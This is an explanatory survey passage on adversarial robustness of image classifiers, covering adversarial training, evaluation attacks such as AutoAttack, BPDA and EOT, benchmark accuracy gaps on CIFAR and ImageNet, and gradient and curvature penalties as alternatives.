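# Why alternatives to adversarial training have not closed the robustness-accuracy gap in practice

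## What robustness and accuracy measure, and what adversarial training does

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. Neural-network image classifiers are very vulnerable to such inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, an ordinary network classifies about 95% of the test images correctly. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range can reduce that accuracy to zero. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer despite such changes.

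The standard way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which means training it on attacked images. Networks trained this way resist many attacks, but they usually misclassify more ordinary images than networks trained without it, and they still misclassify a large share of attacked ones. Researchers have proposed many other defences, hoping to get the same protection with a smaller loss of accuracy, but the strongest measured results still come from adversarial training.

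### Threat models and budgets

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what they know. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the leaderboard of the same name, gives the usual definition of a successful adversarial perturbation. Given a classifier f, an input x with correct label y, and a set Δ of allowed changes, it is a change δ in Δ for which the class with the highest score at x + δ is no longer y. The set Δ must be small enough that y remains the true label of every altered input.

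In most work, Δ contains every change up to a size ε, called the perturbation budget. The budget depends on how size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so this ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change each value by up to eight steps. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of higher-resolution photographs, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

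These budgets allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to move one value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget does not allow. Robustness under one measure therefore does not imply robustness under the other.

Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's full design and weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

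### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size; Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. This number is an upper estimate, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that a better one would find.

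Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the same quantity. It is the share of test inputs that a network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The RobustBench leaderboard contains one CIFAR-10 network with both figures, a small five-layer model trained for provable robustness. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, and its certified accuracy is 32.24%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Most networks on the leaderboard have no such proof, so confidence in their robustness depends on the quality of the attack.

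### The adversarial training objective

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L small, where the loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

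Here S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If training could bring the inner loss close to zero on every input, no allowed perturbation would fool the network.

The inner problem has many local maxima and no exact solution in practice. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows for an ℓ∞ budget:

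1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's colour values, holding the weights fixed. The sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the budget, which here means clipping any value that has moved more than ε from the original.
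5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The training step then updates the weights in the usual way, using the loss at the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a valid direction for reducing the whole objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

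The evidence that PGD finds attacks nearly as bad as the worst was experimental. For a handful of test images, the team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points per image, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. The conjecture has held up fairly well. They reported about 47% robust accuracy for their public CIFAR-10 model, and the much stronger standard test described below measured 44.04%.

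### TRADES and its weight β

The objective above trains only on attacked images and gives the developer no direct control over how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from an identity. An input counts as a robust error either because the network misclassifies it already, or because the network classifies it correctly but the decision boundary passes within ε of it. Robust error is therefore natural error plus what they call boundary error. Their method, TRADES, penalises the two parts separately:

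min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The left-hand term trains the network to label clean images correctly. The right-hand term measures how far an attacker can move the output by replacing x with some x′ within the budget. D, the measure of that change, is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. The right-hand term doesn't use the label, so it doesn't penalize a network that gives the same wrong output everywhere around x. The weight β, which the original paper writes as 1/λ, controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and stability.

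Zhang and colleagues measured that rate on a small CIFAR-10 network under a 20-step PGD attack. With β = 0.1, the network reached 91.31% clean and 26.53% robust accuracy. Raising β to 1 lowered clean accuracy by about four points and raised robust accuracy by eighteen (87.01% and 44.68%). Raising it to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another five points and raised robust accuracy by six (81.72% and 50.64%). At least with a fixed network and fixed data, each further point of robust accuracy takes a larger loss of clean accuracy as robustness increases. The TRADES loss is still in use. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used it with β = 5 and ten PGD steps per image to train the network at the top of the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard.

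### Two gaps

Discussions of the "robustness-accuracy gap" often conflate two quantities. The accuracy drop is how much clean accuracy a user gives up by choosing the robust model over a comparable ordinary one. The robustness shortfall is the robust model's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy, or the share of inputs that the model gets right until someone attacks them. Zhang and colleagues call this shortfall the boundary error. Three rows from RobustBench show how much the two quantities can differ.

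| CIFAR-10 network, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Robustness shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0 | 94.78 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 7.64 | 43.10 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 1.10 | 19.97 |

By these measures, the accuracy cost has nearly vanished and the shortfall has halved, though it remains large. Neither number is informative alone. The ordinary network has no accuracy cost but the worst possible shortfall. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is right only one time in ten, yet it has no shortfall because no attack changes its output.

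The 1.10-point gap also understates how much accuracy the 2024 network loses, because the ordinary network in the table is a good deal smaller and Bartoldson and colleagues trained theirs with 300 million additional synthetic images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, argues that robustness papers almost never report an ordinary reference model, and shows how much the choice of reference changes the measured gap. The 2024 network is 5.82 points less accurate than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in that comparison, which reaches 99.50%. Across the 98 robust models on this leaderboard track, the average gap is 12.0 points against that best classifier and 7.6 points against networks of the same or a similar architecture. The architecture-matched figure comes closer to isolating the effect of robust training, although more than half of the matches on this track use a related architecture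 rather than the same one.

### Why measured robustness is often wrong

Gradient masking can make a defence score well under attack without making it robust. Attacks such as PGD follow gradients to find adversarial examples, and some defences make the gradients useless while leaving those examples in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 with claimed but unproven white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one in part. The other two were both forms of adversarial training.

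Masking can often be detected by checking how attacks behave. On a sound defence, a many-step attack should beat a one-step attack, a white-box attack should beat a black-box one, and an attacker with an unlimited budget should always succeed. If any of these fails, the attack is probably missing adversarial examples that exist. The k-Winners-Take-All defence is a clear example of deliberate masking. It keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input switches units on and off and makes the network's output jump. Its robust accuracy was originally reported as 52.4%. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports that one gradient-based attack found no adversarial examples, while a random search that ignores gradients cut accuracy to 20.44%. Four attacks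 together cut it to 18.50%, and RobustBench now lists 7.40% after further restarts.

Masking can also arise by accident. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, shrinks as the network's confidence grows. If the scores are large enough, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD stops changing the input. Dividing all scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing the network's decisions. Croce and Hein found one network with 89.48% accuracy under an attack on the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% under the same search with a different loss.

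Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and, whenever progress stalls, halve it and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that divides the correct class's lead over the target class by the spread among the top scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, is the random search already mentioned. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 published models, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them and more than thirty for eight.

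AutoAttack is only a minimum test, which is how Croce and Hein proposed it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. The defences came from leading conferences, and nearly all had already undergone an adaptive evaluation by their own authors. Most gave no more protection than an undefended baseline. The original evaluations tended to reuse an attack built for an earlier defence, or to maximise a loss that could be high without the attack succeeding. The successful attacks were simpler than the failed ones and used only known tools, but no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

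Two of those tools recur in almost every evaluation of an unusual defence. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in their 2018 study, deals with steps that have no usable gradient. Suppose a defence applies a filter g to each image before the classifier f, such as one that rounds colours to a few levels. The rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. But the filter must leave images roughly unchanged, or the classifier would fail on clean inputs. The attacker therefore runs the real filter on the forward pass and treats g as the identity when computing gradients, which gives the gradient of f at g(x). Any other differentiable function that approximates the filter can be used in place of the identity. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations, but the errors matter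 little over many steps.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking defences that use randomness. If a defence adds noise to the input or shifts it at random, a gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker instead maximises the average loss over the randomness. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling the defence several times at each step and averaging the results. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make attacks that survive changes of viewpoint and lighting. They printed a toy turtle with an adversarial surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from varied positions. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. An attack that takes twenty samples per step needs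 about twenty times as much computation.

Partly for these reasons, RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, random components, or an optimisation loop at test time. Several families of alternatives to adversarial training belong to one of these groups. No standard test exists for them, so their published figures deserve more suspicion than those of a plain adversarially trained network.

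### Why people want an alternative, and what counts as one

The most familiar complaint about adversarial training is that it lowers accuracy, but it also requires more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measured computation in units of one forward pass (one evaluation of the network). An ordinary training iteration takes about three units. An iteration with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss takes about 27, or nine times as many: twenty for the attack, one for the clean output that the attack needs, two to evaluate the loss and four to compute its gradient.

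Adversarial training takes less compute if the attack uses a single large step, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way at ε = 8 had no resistance to PGD. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to nearly 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under the one-step attack used in training rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Their method adapts the step size to prevent this. The failure suggests that, more generally, protection depends on the attack used in training. It also depends on the measure of distance. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that training on ℓ∞ attacks alone gives only limited robustness under other measures.

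Proposals for improving on adversarial training differ in how much of it they keep. Some replace it, for example by penalising sharp curvature of the loss around each training image or by training for provable bounds. Others, such as TRADES and changes to the data or the step size, modify it but still run the attack during training. A third group adds a component around or inside an already trained model, and in many of the best-scoring cases that model was itself adversarially trained.

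Wrappers are the easiest to misjudge because most of their robustness may come from the base classifier. A fair test compares the wrapper with that classifier alone, using an attack that accounts for the added component. MeanSparse, for example, inserts an extra operation into the 2024 network from the table above. This appears to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but the figure drops to 73.10% when BPDA is applied to the new operation.

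## How large the remaining gap is on standard benchmarks

RobustBench publishes two robust-accuracy figures for each model: the AutoAttack result and the "best known" accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation the site has accepted. These evaluations include adaptive attacks submitted by outside researchers, which RobustBench invites so that new defences do not over-adapt to AutoAttack. The two figures are nearly identical for most entries, but which model ranks first depends on which figure is used.

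### Where the leaderboard stands

In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table of 2 April 2026, the 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues has the highest best-known accuracy. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same small size, but in 100 classes instead of ten. A 2023 network from Wang, Pang and colleagues ranks first in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table of 3 April 2026. Most of the ImageNet and ℓ2 figures below come from the 22 May 2026 copy of the model tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software. Those tables give only one robust accuracy per model, so the MeanSparse AutoAttack figures for these two benchmarks come from Bunzel. The ImageNet leader is a Swin-L, a large vision transformer. The right-hand columns show the best MeanSparse entry.

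| Benchmark and budget | Leader, clean (%) | Leader, best known (%) | MeanSparse, AutoAttack (%) | MeanSparse, best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54 | 84.97 | 87.28 | 84.33 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 | 62.12 | 58.92 |

MeanSparse ranks first on all four benchmarks under AutoAttack, but on none of them when stronger attacks are included. The models that then lead on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in ℓ∞ have robust accuracies close to their AutoAttack results of 73.71% and 42.67%. The drop is larger for a 2021 defence that adds a block based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network. It has 71.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone. Adding attacks computed on the original network and transferred to the modified one lowers this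 to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

Small differences at the top of RobustBench's ImageNet table mean little. The benchmark's instructions specify 5,000 test images, so the 0.12 points between the first two entries represent a difference of six images.

### Stronger models outside the leaderboard

The leaderboard is out of date. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same two ℓ∞ leaders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the newest entries date from 2024.

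On CIFAR-10, newer models have improved clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports a vision transformer with 95.13% clean and 72.03% AutoAttack accuracy. The method still uses adversarial training but adds a loss that makes the classifier's internal features more similar to those of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. The 2025 model it builds on reached 94.35% and 71.31%. Compared with the top-ranked model on the leaderboard, the 2026 model's clean accuracy is 1.45 points higher and its robust accuracy is 1.68 points lower, with 50 million synthetic training images instead of 300 million.

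Their other results change the leaderboard rankings less. On CIFAR-100, their best model, which uses one million synthetic images, reaches 69.95% clean accuracy and 37.43% robust accuracy, well below the leader. On ImageNet, their ConvNeXt-B, a mid-sized convolutional network, reaches 76.30% clean and 56.42% robust accuracy, compared with 76.02% and 55.82% for the same architecture on the leaderboard.

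Scale has made a much bigger difference on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a model with one billion parameters trained on one billion images, more than eleven points above the leaderboard's best figure. The comparison is not like for like, because nearly all of the leaderboard's ImageNet entries use no extra training data, but adversarial training can reach higher accuracy under attack than the leaderboard shows.

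Results from outside the leaderboard also need some allowance for differences in testing. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, for example, tests models on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images and omits one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its figures, including those for existing models, are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. This is most of the margin by which Huang and colleagues improved on the 2025 model, although they tested both models under the same protocol.

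A more serious doubt concerns the synthetic images used to train all of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries. *Rethinking RobustBench* found that these images resemble the test set more closely than the original training images do, and that models improved most on the test images with the closest synthetic counterparts. Training on only the most similar 1% of synthetic images gave robustness comparable to training on all of them. If resemblance to the test set explains much of the improvement, the leading models should do worse on new photographs of the same kinds of objects. The leaderboard cannot show whether they do, because every entry is evaluated on the same test images.

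### Choosing an ordinary model for comparison

Robust accuracy needs only a model and an attack. The accuracy cost also needs an ordinary model to compare with, and the choice can change the answer threefold. WideResNet-28-10 is a convolutional network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a robust version in 2023 that has 92.44% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy cost could be any of the following:

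| Ordinary reference | Reference accuracy (%) | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, as RobustBench lists it | 94.78 | 2.34 |
| Same architecture, as its designers trained it | 96.00 | 3.56 |
| Median of published ordinary classifiers | 98.90 | 6.46 |
| Best published ordinary classifier | 99.50 | 7.06 |

The first two rows use the same architecture but differ by more than a point because their training recipes differ. The 96.00% comes from *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016), the paper that introduced the network.

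The right baseline depends on the question. Someone choosing a classifier to deploy can pick any architecture, so the relevant comparison is with the best ordinary model available. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.32% of unmodified images, more than twelve times the 0.50% error rate of the best ordinary classifier. Measuring the effect of robust training on a network requires holding the architecture, the data and the rest of the recipe fixed, which published figures rarely allow. The robust WideResNet-28-10 was trained on 20 million synthetic images that neither ordinary version had, so even the matched rows probably understate how much robust training reduces accuracy.

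Bunzel made such comparisons for 186 RobustBench models in VanillaBench. Most of the reference results come from Papers with Code, a public collection of benchmark results. For each dataset, the references are the best ordinary classifier, the median, the median of the top ten, and the best available in the year the robust model appeared. Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a related architecture. The table gives the mean loss of accuracy in percentage points.

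| Benchmark | Robust models | Against the best | Against the median | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Matching robust and ordinary models by year hardly changes the comparison with the best ordinary model, because the strongest ordinary classifiers had appeared by 2020 on the CIFAR datasets and by 2022 on ImageNet. The gaps after matching are 11.92, 7.70, 29.40 and 17.76 points, so they do not arise merely from comparing robust models with later ordinary ones.

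### Problems with the VanillaBench figures

The matched column is less reliable than it looks. Of its 184 matches, 94 are proxies, for which Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one. This makes little difference on CIFAR-10 but appears to have introduced an error on CIFAR-100. In VanillaBench, the leading MeanSparse network has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its match, which implies that the match has 95.34%. That is the accuracy of the proxy network, WideResNet-40-8, on CIFAR-10. It cannot be right for CIFAR-100, where WideResNet-28-10 reaches 80.75% and the best classifier of any kind reaches 96.08%. The largest matched gap on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points, implies the same 95.34% for another network of the same type. The mean matched gap of 17.47 points is therefore too high. The mean for exact matches, 13.96 points, is more reliable, though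 it covers only ten models.

Comparisons with the best ordinary model have a different problem, which is that some of those models learned from far more data than any robust model in the study. The ImageNet reference, at 91.00%, is CoCa, which its developers pretrained on a vast collection of web images and captions. Bunzel also computed references from models without extra data, but the best accuracy stayed the same on every dataset, including CoCa's 91.00%, so the filter evidently failed to remove CoCa. Bunzel acknowledges that the data labels on Papers with Code are imperfect. The ImageNet median has the opposite bias, since the list includes results from models that saw only one or a few examples per class, with accuracies as low as 38.1%.

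VanillaBench also describes all 186 models as adversarially trained, which RobustBench's notes contradict. The largest loss of clean accuracy in the study, 54.77 points, is for the small provably robust network, which has 44.73% clean accuracy. Five other CIFAR-10 entries have best-known robust accuracy below 8%, so their clean accuracy can't show how much accuracy a model loses by becoming robust. A mean over every entry therefore reflects the leaderboard's history more than the clean accuracy currently lost to adversarial training.

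The study attributes its smallest clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, 4.27 points, to MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an accurate one. But that gap corresponds to 95.23% clean accuracy, which RobustBench lists for adaptive smoothing, an earlier hybrid by some of the same researchers. MixedNUTS has 95.19%. The study makes a similar mistake on ImageNet, where it attributes MixedNUTS's gap to a single network. Some figure captions also contradict the tables. One gives every robust CIFAR-10 model a clean accuracy below 64%, although the mean in the tables is 87.49%. The tables agree with RobustBench where the two overlap, so they are the part of the study to use.

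None of these errors reverses the main finding. With exact matches only, the mean drop in clean accuracy still ranges from 4.0 to 14.0 points. However, clean accuracy does not fall as consistently as Bunzel suggests. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, three robust networks have clean accuracies between 95.51% and 95.74%, slightly above their proxy's 95.34%.

### The trend since 2018

The next table lists, for each year, the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ entry with the highest best-known robust accuracy. Every drop in accuracy is relative to RobustBench's ordinary WideResNet-28-10, so differences between years reflect only the robust models.

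| Year | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Robustness shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 7.64 | 43.10 |
| 2019 | 89.69 | 59.53 | 5.09 | 30.16 |
| 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 | 3.68 | 25.23 |
| 2021 | 92.23 | 66.56 | 2.55 | 25.67 |
| 2022 | 91.58 | 65.79 | 3.20 | 25.79 |
| 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 1.51 | 22.20 |
| 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 1.10 | 19.97 |

More than half of the reduction in the shortfall came in the first year. Robust accuracy then stayed near 66% from 2020 to 2022 before rising again. It is still well below the roughly 90% at which Bartoldson and colleagues expect it to level off. The 2026 model of Huang and colleagues is 0.35 points more accurate on clean images than the ordinary reference, but its shortfall is still 23.10 points.

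Results on ImageNet have improved similarly. The best entry from 2019 has 62.56% clean and 29.22% robust accuracy, and the current leader, from 2023, has 78.62% and 59.68%. The gap between clean and robust accuracy fell from 33.34 points to 18.94. Part of this progress comes from replacing a ResNet-50, an older and smaller convolutional network, with a large transformer.

On CIFAR-100, the gap between clean and robust accuracy has grown slightly since 2019. The best entry from that year has 59.23% clean and 28.42% robust accuracy, a gap of 30.81 points, while the current leader's gap is 32.56 points. Robust accuracy rose by fourteen points, but clean accuracy rose by sixteen. Of the images the leader classifies correctly, 57% stay correct under attack, up from 48% for the 2019 entry but below the 79% reached on CIFAR-10. Progress on CIFAR-10, the most crowded leaderboard, has not carried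 over fully to CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but ten times as many classes.

### The two gaps on each dataset

Networks with the same architecture allow the fairest comparison between the accuracy loss and the robustness shortfall. The three WideResNet-28-10 rows below use robust networks from one 2023 paper by Wang, Pang and colleagues, and ordinary accuracies from Zagoruyko and Komodakis. The ImageNet row compares two ResNet-50 networks from the tables of Croce and colleagues.

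| Benchmark | Ordinary clean (%) | Robust model, clean (%) | Robust model, attacked (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Robustness shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 96.00 | 95.16 | 83.68 | 0.84 | 11.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.00 | 92.44 | 67.31 | 3.56 | 25.13 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 80.75 | 72.58 | 38.77 | 8.17 | 33.81 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76.52 | 64.02 | 34.96 | 12.50 | 29.06 |

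The shortfall is larger than the cost in every row, by a factor of about fourteen at the top of the table and a little over two at the bottom. The ImageNet cost is probably higher than it would be with current methods, because the robust ResNet-50 dates from 2020; Bunzel's median for exact matches on ImageNet is 7.67 points. The shortfall is still larger when the cost is measured against the best ordinary classifier, which is the harshest reference. For the four leaderboard leaders, the cost and shortfall are then 5.82 and 19.97 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 3.96 and 10.57 on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, 20.86 and 32.56 on CIFAR-100, and 12.38 and 18.94 on ImageNet.

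A method can give up less clean accuracy for robustness and still have a larger shortfall between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean accuracy, almost eight points more than the leader, while its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. Its shortfall is about nine points larger, yet most users would prefer it.

Both gaps depend on the perturbation budget, especially the shortfall between a model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack. When Huang and colleagues tested their best CIFAR-10 model with changes of at most 2/255 per colour value, its accuracy under attack was 91.74%, only 3.39 points below its clean accuracy. At the standard 8/255, the difference is almost seven times as large. The shortfall is therefore much smaller than on the leaderboard for applications that face only very small perturbations.

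Adversarial training can lower accuracy on images altered without any attacker, and clean accuracy may not reveal this loss. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the three adversarially trained ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, however. Across the full set of simulated corruptions, which includes noise and blur, the ordinary network averages 73.46%, while one large network trained against ℓ∞ attacks averages 82.82%.

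## Penalising steep gradients instead of training on attacks

Adversarial training uses most of its computation to search for attacks by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. One way to reduce this computation is to train on ordinary images and penalise the network wherever that gradient is steep. If small changes to an image barely affect the loss, an attacker has little to gain from making them. These penalties do make networks more robust, but on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, they have matched adversarial training only when they include an attack-like search of their own.

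### Gradient and Jacobian penalties

For a small change δ, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's colour values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the attacker's best move in this approximation is to shift every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The loss then rises by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of the gradient's entries. A gradient penalty adds a multiple of that sum to the ordinary loss:

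min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ L(x) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁ ]

If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, setting λ = ε would give the same objective as adversarial training, with no search.

Small slopes add up over a whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a gradient of only 0.01 per value lets an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 raise the loss by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. With cross-entropy loss, that increase lowers the probability of the correct class from 90% to about 34%.

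Reducing the penalty requires differentiating the gradient itself with respect to the weights, a technique Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992 as double backpropagation. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, counted the forward and backward passes per batch. Ordinary training takes two passes, training with a gradient penalty takes five, and adversarial training with three attack steps takes eight. The measured times were 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds, respectively. At this rate, ten attack steps would take 22 passes, so the gradient penalty's advantage grows with the number of attack steps.

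However, the loss gradient is an unreliable measure of sensitivity. For cross-entropy it equals Jᵀ(p − y), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every colour value. As confidence in the correct class grows, p approaches y and the gradient shrinks, no matter how sensitive the scores are. A network can therefore lower the penalty by becoming more confident, without removing its adversarial examples.

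A Jacobian penalty avoids this problem by adding λ‖J‖², usually the sum of the squares of the entries of J (30,720 of them on CIFAR-10). *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) reports that penalising a norm based on the largest row of J gives better clean and robust accuracy than three established choices on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The comparison doesn't show how close any of these penalties comes to adversarial training. *DREG* (2026) penalises the derivatives of each layer separately, partly because penalising the whole network's derivatives takes a lot of computation.

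### What the gradient leaves out

Both penalties describe the network only at the original image. A second-order expansion shows what they miss:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. Suppose the gradient is zero but the curvature along the attack direction is 1. An attack that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a squared length of 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3.02, so the loss still rises by half of that, about 1.5. This lowers the probability of the correct class from 90% to about 20%, a larger fall than the gradient caused in the earlier example.

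The gradient term grows in proportion to the budget, and the curvature term grows with the square of the budget. The table shows the same two examples at smaller budgets.

| Budget ε | Rise in loss from a gradient of 0.01 per value | Rise in loss from a curvature of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2/255 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 4/255 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 8/255 | 0.96 | 1.51 |

With these values, a gradient penalty deals with most of the danger at 1/255 and less than half of it at 8/255.

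Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) used the expansion in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* to bound the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a two-class decision. Both the upper and the lower bound shrink as the largest curvature ν grows. When the gradient is zero, both bounds equal √(2c/ν), where c is the rise in loss needed for a misclassification. Quadrupling the curvature therefore halves the distance to the nearest adversarial example, even though the gradient at the image is still zero. They also warned that small gradients can be a form of gradient masking.

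Most older networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The class scores of such a network are piecewise linear in the image, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and their gradients change in jumps. Measuring curvature usefully therefore requires comparing gradients at two points some distance apart.

### Penalising curvature

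Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had noticed that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around test images. To find out whether the flattening causes the robustness or only accompanies it, they flattened the loss directly. Their method, CURE, adds this term to the loss:

γ · ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

The direction z is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length one, and h sets the distance between the two points. Penalising every direction would take too much computation, and the gradient usually points in a direction of high curvature. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the average overlap between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

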